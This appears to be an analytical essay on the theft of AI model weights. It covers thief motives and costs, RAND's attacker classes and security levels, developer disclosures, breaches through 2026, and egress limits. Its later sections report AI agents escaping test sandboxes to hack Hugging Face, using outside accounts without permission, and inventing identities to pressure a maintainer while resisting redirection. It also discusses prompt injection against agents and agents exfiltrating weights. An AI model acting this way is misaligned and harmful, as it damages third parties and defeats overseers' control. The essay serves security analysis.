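A thief who wants to run 10,000 agents needs 500 of these servers, which hold 4,000 chips and draw around five megawatts. Renting them would cost about $105 million a year, and in that year the agents would work as many hours as 42,000 people. Running 100,000 agents would cost more than $1 billion a year.

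The rent and the memory per session are assumptions, and either could be wrong by a factor of several. Many recent models also run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token. Correcting for these things would change the totals but would not close the gap between the two cases. A small organisation can afford one server and might rent it without attracting attention, while 10,000 agents require a budget and a site that few organisations have. The thief also needs people to choose the targets and read what the agents send back, which would take many analysts for 10,000 agents.

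Tse and colleagues argue that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They wrote their framework jointly with Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. Based on the arithmetic, they appear to be right about large-scale use but to somewhat understate the risk of small-scale use.

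### Who would want the weights

Premise 4 also requires a thief who can do something serious with the model. Banerjee's post, which he describes as hastily written, finds several possible motives weak. Selling public access would be unprofitable, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. If it offered a stolen model that OpenAI had not yet released, OpenAI would presumably release its own best model and win the customers back. A thief might instead sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. The reader who raised file formats complained that some of these are reasons not to steal. That is correct, and those reasons rule out thieves who want to make money by running or reselling the model.

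An intelligence service doesn't need customers or profit, so economies of scale matter much less to it. Banerjee suggests that attackers could use a model without its safeguards for mass surveillance or weapons development. The computing required varies widely by use. Reading a whole population's messages would take an enormous number of sessions, but looking for a way into one telephone company might take only a few. Premise 4 therefore holds for any state with large data centres. For selected break-ins, it probably also holds for a poorer state with a handful of servers and good hackers.

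Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI privately uses a future model that makes its research five times faster. A country that steals the model gets the same speedup and could overtake the leader. Ten months of catching up would then take two. This is too simple, because the developer still has the model and research also depends on chips, which the theft does not provide. The theft would end the developer's monopoly on faster research but would not necessarily put the thief ahead. Even a smaller gain could be very valuable to a government that believes it is in a race.

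A state also has reason to hold back. Developers would tighten their security after discovering a theft, so the state might get only one chance, although Banerjee suspects it would get many because security is hard. A state that expected only one chance would do well to wait for a model far ahead of all others, and the theft argument is most worrying for that kind of model.

Criminal groups could use an agent that can break into computers. Ladish told Filan that people will certainly use AI for ransomware if it helps, because the industry already exists, though he could not say how effective it would be. One large ransom could pay for a gang's server. Twenty agents running around the clock could do real harm to hospitals and small firms, so premise 4 holds for criminals on a modest scale. It is less clear how they would get the weights. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that less capable attackers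 could steal them unless AI made attack much easier than defence, and in that case he would be more afraid of states.

Activists might steal a model in order to publish it. They would need almost no computers, since everyone who downloaded the file would supply their own, so premise 4 holds more easily for them than for anyone else. Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to do the same, because being caught would harm them diplomatically and developers can recognise their own models. For instance, a developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appeared in public.

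Unlike activists, rival AI companies have the chips, the harnesses and the engineers, and could probably have a stolen model working sooner than most governments. But they could not sell it openly without risking discovery, and if they only took some of the developer's business, the harm would be commercial and premise 4 would fail. The premise would hold if the company secretly used the model to build something more dangerous, or if it was working for a government. Ladish described how such a theft might go wrong even if the developer had made its model safe. Safeguards tend to slow a system down or make it less capable. A company that has stolen a competitor's model is behind in the race, and can see that removing the safeguards would immediately give it a more powerful tool.

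## How well developers' security would hold against a state

According to premise 3, a capable state can steal the weights while they still matter. The public evidence on this is mostly expert judgement, and much of it uses a scale that RAND published in 2024.

### Five classes of attacker

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, six were security specialists in government, six came from the security industry, and the others were independent experts on AI or insider threats. With their help, RAND divided attacks into five classes by *operational capacity*, meaning the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. It then defined five *security levels*, each of which should withstand the corresponding class of attack.

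| Class | Resources behind one operation | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
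| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and a state's help | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than countries. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even the strongest states mount OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. Whether a state such as China could steal a model therefore depends partly on how much it wants that model. A state that valued the weights at $100 million, the resale price Banerjee mentioned, might well spend $10 million on a standard operation with a fair chance of success, but it would not spend $1 billion. OC5 is relevant only to a model that a government sees as a source of national power.

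RAND describes an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart "most" standard operations by leading institutions, and an SL5 system as one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of their top-priority operations. So some operations would succeed even where the defence matches the attacker.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 *attack vectors*, methods that bring a thief closer to copying the weights. A method qualified if the researchers found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, first commenting on draft scores and then debating them in workshops. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.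 The table gives one example from each of the nine groups.

| Group (number of methods) | Example | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking an employee | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access controls (4) | Exploiting faulty code in the access system | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
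| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Planting flaws in machine-learning software that the developer uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching protected data or networks (3) | Entering a network that has no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Getting past locks and guards | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising services or equipment that the company buys | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Getting a spy hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |

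A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 of the 38 methods, a standard state operation on nine, and criminals and insiders on two.

The chances of stealing a leading model are probably lower than these estimates. The experts imagined an ordinary technology company with SL1 security, and leading AI developers presumably do better. The experts also counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief a step closer, and a theft usually takes several steps. If a theft takes four steps and each has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed about 41% of the time.

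On the other hand, the scores describe a single operation, and a state can try again. If one operation has a chance *p* of stealing the weights, and *n* operations succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an intelligence service made 20 independent attempts to steal a model's weights, each with a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. The real chance would be lower, because a defence that stops one attempt tends to stop similar ones, and a developer who discovers an attempt will look for others. Even so, a developer can stop nearly every attempt and still lose the weights to an intelligence service that keeps trying.

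RAND counts eight methods that are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but open to states. They include getting a spy hired and, presumably, putting pressure on the company through someone with influence over it. A company prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. All five methods in the human intelligence group, which includes bribery and extortion, score 5 for a top-priority operation. Encryption does little to protect the weights if the thief is blackmailing someone who has permission to use them.

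### What the upper levels require

The requirements are easier to picture from the position of a researcher who wants to run an experiment on a new model.

At SL2, the weights stay on servers and are never on a researcher's laptop. She logs in with a hardware key, and the servers record what she does. Most of SL2 is ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at this level, so it offers little protection if the researcher has taken a bribe.

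At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may be an employee or may have stolen an employee's access. Researchers can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and sensitive operations need a second person's approval. The company sets traps for intruders and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems. It monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also needs two independent layers of defence, in case one fails.

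At SL4, the company builds restrictions into hardware at critical points instead of trusting ordinary software. The hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are kept. *Confidential computing*, which runs the model inside a protected area of the chip, shields the weights even while they are in use. Researchers leave their phones outside, and the company vets its investors and occasionally tests the integrity of its staff. The security team needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and its members regularly try to steal the weights themselves. Because a state may hold many zero-days, the company needs four layers of defence.

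SL5 requires eight layers of defence. The weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers, and anyone who goes near the weights is supervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. Researchers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a critical system that has failed, even while customers are waiting. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for facilities at this level.

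A developer's security level depends on its weakest point, because a thief who finds an unprotected copy of the weights on a forgotten server can ignore every other measure. This makes it hard to judge a company's level from outside, and RAND did not attempt it. RAND compiled its requirements from interviews, official guidance and research, and offered them as a rough benchmark rather than a formal standard. Anyone who says a particular developer is "at SL3" is making their own judgement in RAND's terms.

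### Disagreement about states

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed mostly on details about SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about states. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a developer can make premise 3 false by completing SL3, but if the second is right, no amount of spending will make it false. This disagreement is not visible in the averaged scores. Estimates also varied more for spying, physical intrusion and the supply chain than for ordinary hacking, and states are the attackers best able to combine all of these.

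The pessimists seem to have the better case against SL3. Attacks become public only if somebody detects and discloses them, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of high-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. An expert who reasons from published cases will therefore tend to underestimate what states can do.

Estimates of cost can mislead in the same way, by suggesting that few attackers would bother. A flaw giving control of the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little. New flaws also keep turning up, even in software that thousands of experts rely on. In the nine years covered by RAND, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so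 a capable intelligence service probably has several available at any time.

Extreme pessimism is harder to accept. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. A thief inside the network would still have to get them out unnoticed. But isolating the network does not guarantee security. A top-priority operation scores 4, meaning a 60–80% chance, on getting into an isolated network, even though the experts assumed that the isolation was genuine.

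### Where developers stand

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave a rare public estimate of where developers stood on the scale. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5. She put most leading developers somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. She said a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some others were much lower.

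Thiergart presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody states it publicly. Her work with the companies informs it, but she also leads an effort to improve security and may be inclined to see a large gap. The estimate is also old for this industry, and some developers may have reached a higher level since. Thiergart mentioned in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. The SL2 benchmark rules this out, which suggests that parts of the industry had not even reached SL2.

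She also explained why developers cannot simply copy the methods of a secret government programme. American security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing information into compartments would slow research more than companies could tolerate. These are reasons to expect slow progress through SL4 and SL5, the security levels at which a state's best methods begin to matter.

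Assessments from 2026 do not give levels for individual companies, but they suggest that developers' security might not hold against a state. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI data centres "may be unable to withstand" attacks by the best-resourced actors. In July, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the 2024 scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It said that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. This is a guess about know-how rather than weights, and the lower levels are not designed to stop states. For the top two levels, the report said, developers might need support from the national security community.

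*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides more indirect evidence from a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere on what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had included confidential computing in SL4 two years earlier and thought it feasible in the near term. Its high ranking in the survey suggests that leading developers had not yet put it in place everywhere.

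Gekker and colleagues also write that developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone. Some of the authors have a financial interest in that conclusion. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the paper recommends more of both. The authors disclose this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the recommendations.

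The assessments are less independent than they look. Sella Nevo helped write RAND's 2024 report and co-wrote both papers from July 2026. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on the 2024 report and the survey, and informally reviewed the work of Bengio and colleagues. Thiergart used the scale from the 2024 report. Such overlap is probably unavoidable in so new a field, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

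The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* sees a huge amount of progress over two years, including many more people who want to work on the problem. That interest does not in itself make weights more secure, though, and the speaker still concludes that the companies are not on track.

### What OpenAI discloses

Developers could clear up some of this themselves, but Bengio and colleagues describe developers' security commitments as uneven. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, illustrates what readers can and cannot learn from such documents.

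OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and when it moves them. It requires more than one form of identification for access, keeps detailed logs, and requires several people to approve some kinds of access. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces to the model's parameters, and the company limits how fast they can do so. It screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. Its own staff and outside assessors test these controls.

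Encryption, logging and strong identification belong to SL1 and SL2. Approval by several people, restricted interfaces and an insider-threat programme are typical of SL3. The list therefore fits Thiergart's estimate fairly well, but can't confirm it, because it doesn't show how well OpenAI has built each control or whether the controls cover every copy of the weights. OpenAI also calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may have stronger defences that it prefers not to describe. For instance, SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, and OpenAI doesn't say how it enforces its own limit.

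OpenAI also does not specify which attackers it expects these controls to stop. It mentions neither foreign intelligence services nor any of RAND's levels. OpenAI has not thereby admitted that states are out of scope, but a regulator could find every control in place and still not know whether the company believes it could stop a state.

The certificates that OpenAI cites don't show that its security would hold against a state. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant checks whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of time. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. Both are useful, and a company that failed them would be vulnerable to much weaker thieves. But neither tests a company against 100 specialists who spend a year trying to break in. A much better test would be to have people with intelligence experience try to steal the weights, which is the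 kind of exercise that SL4 calls for. OpenAI reports that it uses red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but its framework does not give the results.

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm from the development, *storage*, use or deployment of its models, which agrees with METR's view that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it. But if the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI spells out only that it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. Withholding deployment does not protect the stored weights from theft.

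### Why better evidence is scarce

Companies have good reason to say little about their security, because a full account of a successful test attack would help real attackers find weaknesses. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly publish everything about their threats and defences, but adds that the public has an interest in security that protects more than a company's profits.

Governments know more than developers about what foreign intelligence services can do, but they keep much of it secret, so developers may be missing information about their attackers. Gekker and colleagues list the sharing of classified threat intelligence with developers among the measures that still need to be built. Outsiders also lack an agreed way to check developers' security. Gekker and colleagues include protocols for such audits on the same list, and these came seventh in their ranking.

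The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. Suppose that, before hearing this, somebody puts the chance that a state has already stolen a leading model at *q*, and the chance that such a theft would have become public at *r*. After hearing that there is no confirmed case, the estimate should fall to

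q(1 − r) / (1 − qr).

If *q* is 30%, the estimate drops to about 8% when *r* is 80%, but only to about 26% when *r* is 20%. These figures are invented, but the national security experts' remark that the vast majority of high-end state attacks stay secret suggests that *r* is low. A developer with excellent monitoring would have more reason to be reassured than the public, since it would be more likely to notice a theft.

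The same uncertainty can favour the developers. They may have defences that no outsider knows about, and an intelligence service may have tried and failed many times without anyone announcing it. The secrecy is a reason to be less confident in any estimate of premise 3, including a high one.

### From "could" to "will"

The evidence suggests that one of the most capable states could probably steal a leading model if it made the theft a top priority. Thiergart estimated that most developers had at best enough security to stop criminals and insiders (SL3), two levels below what stopping such a state would require. That higher level was out of reach in 2024, and in 2025 Thiergart said the industry was not on track to have the option of using it. For the claim to be wrong, either the experts who thought SL3 sufficient against every attacker must be right, or developers must have greatly improved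 their security without telling the public. Both are possible, but less likely than the claim being true.

It is a much larger step to the claim that any state *will* steal the weights. The probability of theft in the rough formula for expected harm, *p*, is really a product:

p = (chance that the state tries) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries).

Nearly all the expert evidence concerns the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is 80% but the state has only a 50% chance of trying, *p* is 40%. Even the strongest states can run only a handful of OC5 operations, and they also have weapons programmes and rival governments' secrets to target. A government might also fear retaliation, as a deterrence strategy intends, or find that a published model is good enough. The first factor, the chance that a state tries, is likely to be highest for an agent far ahead of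 its rivals.

More states might be able to steal a developer's weights than the two or three that people usually have in mind. RAND puts many intelligence agencies in OC4, one class above what SL3 should stop. A medium-sized state with a competent service therefore has some chance against a developer at SL3, though the experts disagreed about how large that chance is. Most governments have no such service and would have to buy the weights, or help stealing them, from someone else.

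RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign intelligence service that wants to avoid discovery. It warns that a developer will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services have used state power at home. Such a government may be able to send officials to the data centre, and no encryption scheme will help if they can compel the people who hold the keys to hand them over.

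Premise 3 also requires the thief to succeed while the weights still matter, which a state could do by getting inside the company before the model is trained. An OC4 operation can take a year and an OC5 operation several, so an intelligence service that began when the developer announced an agent would probably be too late if the agent's lead were only nine months, as in the invented example earlier. But most of that time goes into getting inside by finding flaws, recruiting an employee, or compromising a supplier, and none of this has to wait for a particular model. An advanced intruder can often stay in a network for years before anyone notices, and the developer may train several models in that time. If the service already had access to the right servers, it could take the agent soon after training ended, perhaps before any customer had used it.

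## What breaches and escapes up to 2026 show

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in 2026, though an intelligence service could have taken a leading model without the public knowing. The closest recorded events are break-ins and insider cases at the big developers, and a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them.

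### Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for an account of their defences. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing an advanced model, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger everyone. The companies did not immediately comment, and none appears to have published an answer since. Alper writes that few thefts of weights are known, a looser statement than the one Bengio and colleagues make.

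Khanna was right to ask about attempts, because a count of them would say more than another assurance that nobody has stolen anything. Suppose a developer has caught *n* independent attempts and none succeeded. The success rate *s* at which such a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty is given by

(1 − s)^n = 0.05,

so *s* is roughly 3/n. Sixty failed attempts would suggest a success rate below about 5%. Unfortunately, the developer can count only the attempts it noticed, and a successful one is the most likely to be missing from the total. The figure would be a fair guide to clumsy thieves and a poor one to an intelligence service.

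### Chat, code and documents

In April 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express. Nobody has suggested that the intruder reached the weights. OpenAI's executives decided not to tell the public, on the grounds that the intruder had obtained nothing about customers or partners, according to The Blaze, which cites New York Times reporting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, was more worried. After the break-in, he sent members of the board an internal memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

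Outsiders got further in July 2026, when three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes this as security testing, and OpenAI thanked the researchers afterwards, though that does not establish that it had agreed to the test beforehand. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls.

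In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems announced a similar intrusion at Anthropic. It claimed to have reached Slack channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic account records, which does not contradict Cathedral's claim because the list may be incomplete. Neither company mentioned weights. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox article, says Cathedral needed less than 12 hours and the intruders at OpenAI needed 72. It also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thinks such chats can reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruders never get the weights.

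Three people with three days and a commercial AI model are much closer to a lone professional, RAND's second class of attacker, than to a state. RAND's levels describe the defences around the weights, and the intruders did not get that far, so the break-in does not show that OpenAI's weights have only SL1 protection. We don't know whether they could have gone further, because researchers who break in to demonstrate a weakness usually stop once they have done so.

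In August 2026, somebody stole API credits from METR, the AI evaluator. These credits pay for using a model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers, where classifiers and monitors still apply. The developer can also cancel the credits once it learns of the theft. Premise 2 therefore does not apply to a thief who has only credits.

### People already inside

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, so he did not have to break in. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, the indictment alleges that he copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He allegedly did this between May 2022 and May 2023 without setting off an alarm, although Google ran software to catch such leaks. While he was in China, a colleague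 scanned his badge at an American office to make it look as if he were at work. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024) reports that the more than 500 files in the charges against Ding covered components of Google's AI data centres, such as the chips and the software that assigns work to them. He did not take weights. The case bears more on premise 4, since someone who had stolen a model could use such knowledge to run it on thousands of chips. Ding's method would also have been impractical for weights, because at ten megabytes a file, a one-terabyte model would take 100,000 uploads. The case is good evidence that a trusted employee can leak documents for a year, but only weak evidence that he could leak a model.

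On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with planting it. *Here's what we know about the man* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his lawyer denies any foreign plot. According to a court filing, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, and he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI says it has "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. A recorder can't copy a model, but it might capture conversations about where the weights are kept and who can reach them, which would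 help someone plan a theft.

Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, that it expected this to continue, and that states and competitors might pressure staff after they join. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Meta keeps its most advanced laboratory in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Companies don't usually spend this much on a purely theoretical danger, though a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose every danger it can think of.

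### When the agent is the intruder

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own technical report, as summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI paused some of its model work afterwards and conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to early signals. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, published a letter to OpenAI noting that the intrusion seems to have begun several days before the company knew of it.

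There is no public sign that OpenAI's weights left the company, and the attack did not require it. An agent can attack another company the same way it repaired the billing program, by sending commands over a network from the developer's servers. OpenAI could have stopped the attack by switching off its servers, but that would not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. "Escape", the usual word for the incident, is therefore a little misleading in a discussion of theft.

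Anthropic, Meta and Google have also described their models hacking, or trying to hack, systems outside a test. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice used real outside accounts and services without permission during its cyber tests, though the task did not require it. The total number of such episodes is unknown. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. The letter also asked about reports, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied, that monitoring systems were disconnected during some earlier tests.

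These incidents matter to the security of the weights because agentic training rewards models for working around obstacles. When the billing agent's tests failed, it looked for another way to finish the job, and the engineer was glad that it did. A model with the same habit may respond to a refused password by looking for another one. The habit went further in an AISI test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, where the task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. When its first efforts failed, the model tried to get malware into a real software project and invented identities to press the project's human maintainer into approving the change. Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*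 (2026). Anthropic says its newer models are less prone to this.

Now give such a model a job inside the company that made it. An agent that helps to train the next model has to start programs on the machines where weights are kept, so it begins its working day at a place that an outside thief might need a year to reach. Its commands look much like those of the engineers around it. It also works in thousands of copies. If a developer runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one session in ten million involves an attempt to copy the weights somewhere they shouldn't be, the expected number of attempts in a year is

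10,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

which means roughly a 31% chance of at least one. The rate is invented, and an attempt is a long way from a success. But the developer would need an extraordinarily well-behaved model to rule out attempts altogether.

An agent could help a state steal it even if it doesn't want to escape. An outsider could plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and so make use of its employee-level access. The agent could also carelessly paste a working password into a public file while trying to finish another task. If a model did copy itself to a rented server on its own initiative, a state would still have to find it there for premise 3 to hold, though a rented server is a much easier target than the developer's data centre.

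So agentic training may increase both the probability of theft, *p* in the rough formula, and the harm a theft does. This strengthens the case for withholding such training, but it equally strengthens the case for supervision, because approval rules and monitors work on an agent that is still inside the developer's systems. The better choice depends on how good the supervision is, and OpenAI's in July was evidently not good enough. Reuters' sources said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where it stress-tests new models, though OpenAI says it now does.

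### AI in attack and defence

State hackers have begun to use these agents too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations worldwide. A small number of the attempts succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The agents have improved a good deal since, so Hacktron's success ten months later, with three people against one of the world's most heavily targeted companies, is probably a better guide to what a small team can now do.

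AI also removes the accidental protection of having too much material for a person to search. OpenAI's main code repository was so large and tangled that some attackers may have given up on it in the past, according to people who know it, but an agent can read all of it. An agent can also read years of chat messages to find the two or three that mention where a model is stored, which would have taken a human spy months.

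In the AISI test, Mythos 5, one of the strongest models yet built for hacking, failed in its first attempts on a simulated network. It then turned to deceiving the maintainer of a public project. Much human hacking also relies on deceiving people, but this way of breaking in is likely to attract attention. An intelligence service trying to steal weights would still need skilled people to direct its agents and clean up after them, particularly if it hoped to stay unnoticed.

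Defenders also have some advantages. The developer of a new model decides who uses it first, so it can give defenders a head start. Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for the general public but let selected organisations use it to look for flaws in software. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 groups had access by June 2026, including makers of code that many other companies rely on. Fixing these flaws leaves intelligence services with fewer zero-days. OpenAI says it used its own AI to work out who had planted the recorder.

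A head start helps only those who use it, however. An agent can find a flaw in hours, but an organisation can take months to install the repair on every machine that needs it. In August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources, which suggests there was a lot to repair. Better software also doesn't protect against an employee who is being blackmailed. On balance, AI has probably made it easier to break into a developer's ordinary systems over the past two years. It's less clear whether AI has made the weights easier to steal, because a developer can isolate them from nearly everything else.

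### Safe, or stolen and unnoticed

Developers can reasonably argue that their security has protected what matters most, the model weights. Intruders have read their chat messages and code, insiders have taken documents, and an agent has attacked another company, but no thief is known to have obtained the weights. This is roughly what we would expect if developers guarded weights much more closely than everything else, as OpenAI says it does.

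These cases suggest that the public cannot count on learning of a theft. Hacktron and Cathedral announced their own break-ins, which no intelligence service would do. OpenAI did not make the 2023 intrusion public. Google's alarms did not go off for a year, and OpenAI took days to learn what its own agents were doing. The law may not require disclosure either. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California's new statute on advanced AI did not oblige OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. When a company says that it has "no indications" of theft, the value of the statement depends on how well the company can detect theft.

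It is also possible that no state has yet seriously tried to steal model weights. Chinese companies have been able to improve their models by distillation, training them on the answers of American models, and this may have made theft seem unnecessary. If so, the clean record is weak evidence about the strength of the defences or the skill of the thieves.

Of these, an undetected theft seems the least likely for any particular model, though nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services can say so with much more confidence. The lack of public reports is weak evidence against it, but the record is more informative about the early stages of a theft. Suppose a thief has to get into the company, move around its ordinary systems, reach the machines that hold the weights, and get the file out unnoticed. After Hacktron and Cathedral, we might treat the first two steps as nearly certain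 for a state. If each of the other two has an even chance, a single operation succeeds about 25% of the time. If the developer could cut the chance of getting the file out to one in twenty, the figure would fall to about 2.5%, even with the thief already inside the company.

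## Keeping the weights inside the data centre

A thief who has reached the machines that hold a model still has to get the weights out. Most secrets are small, like a password or the name of a spy, but a leading model's weights fill terabytes. Customers receive only the text that the model produces, so a developer can allow enough outgoing traffic for the text but too little for the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt worked this idea out in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). An *egress limit* is a cap on how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. It is fairly simple to enforce, and if separate equipment enforces it, it holds even when a thief has completely taken over the servers.

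The model in the first example is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out overnight on a line that carries one gigabit a second, since the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 GB a day, the same transfer takes 200 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance and leaves none for customers.

Those 200 days count towards the delay, *d*, in the rough formula for expected harm. In the example with a nine-month lead, the thief had three useful months, which another six and a half months of waiting would use up. The thief would still get the weights, but too late for them to be useful. A cap could therefore make premise 3 false without making theft impossible.

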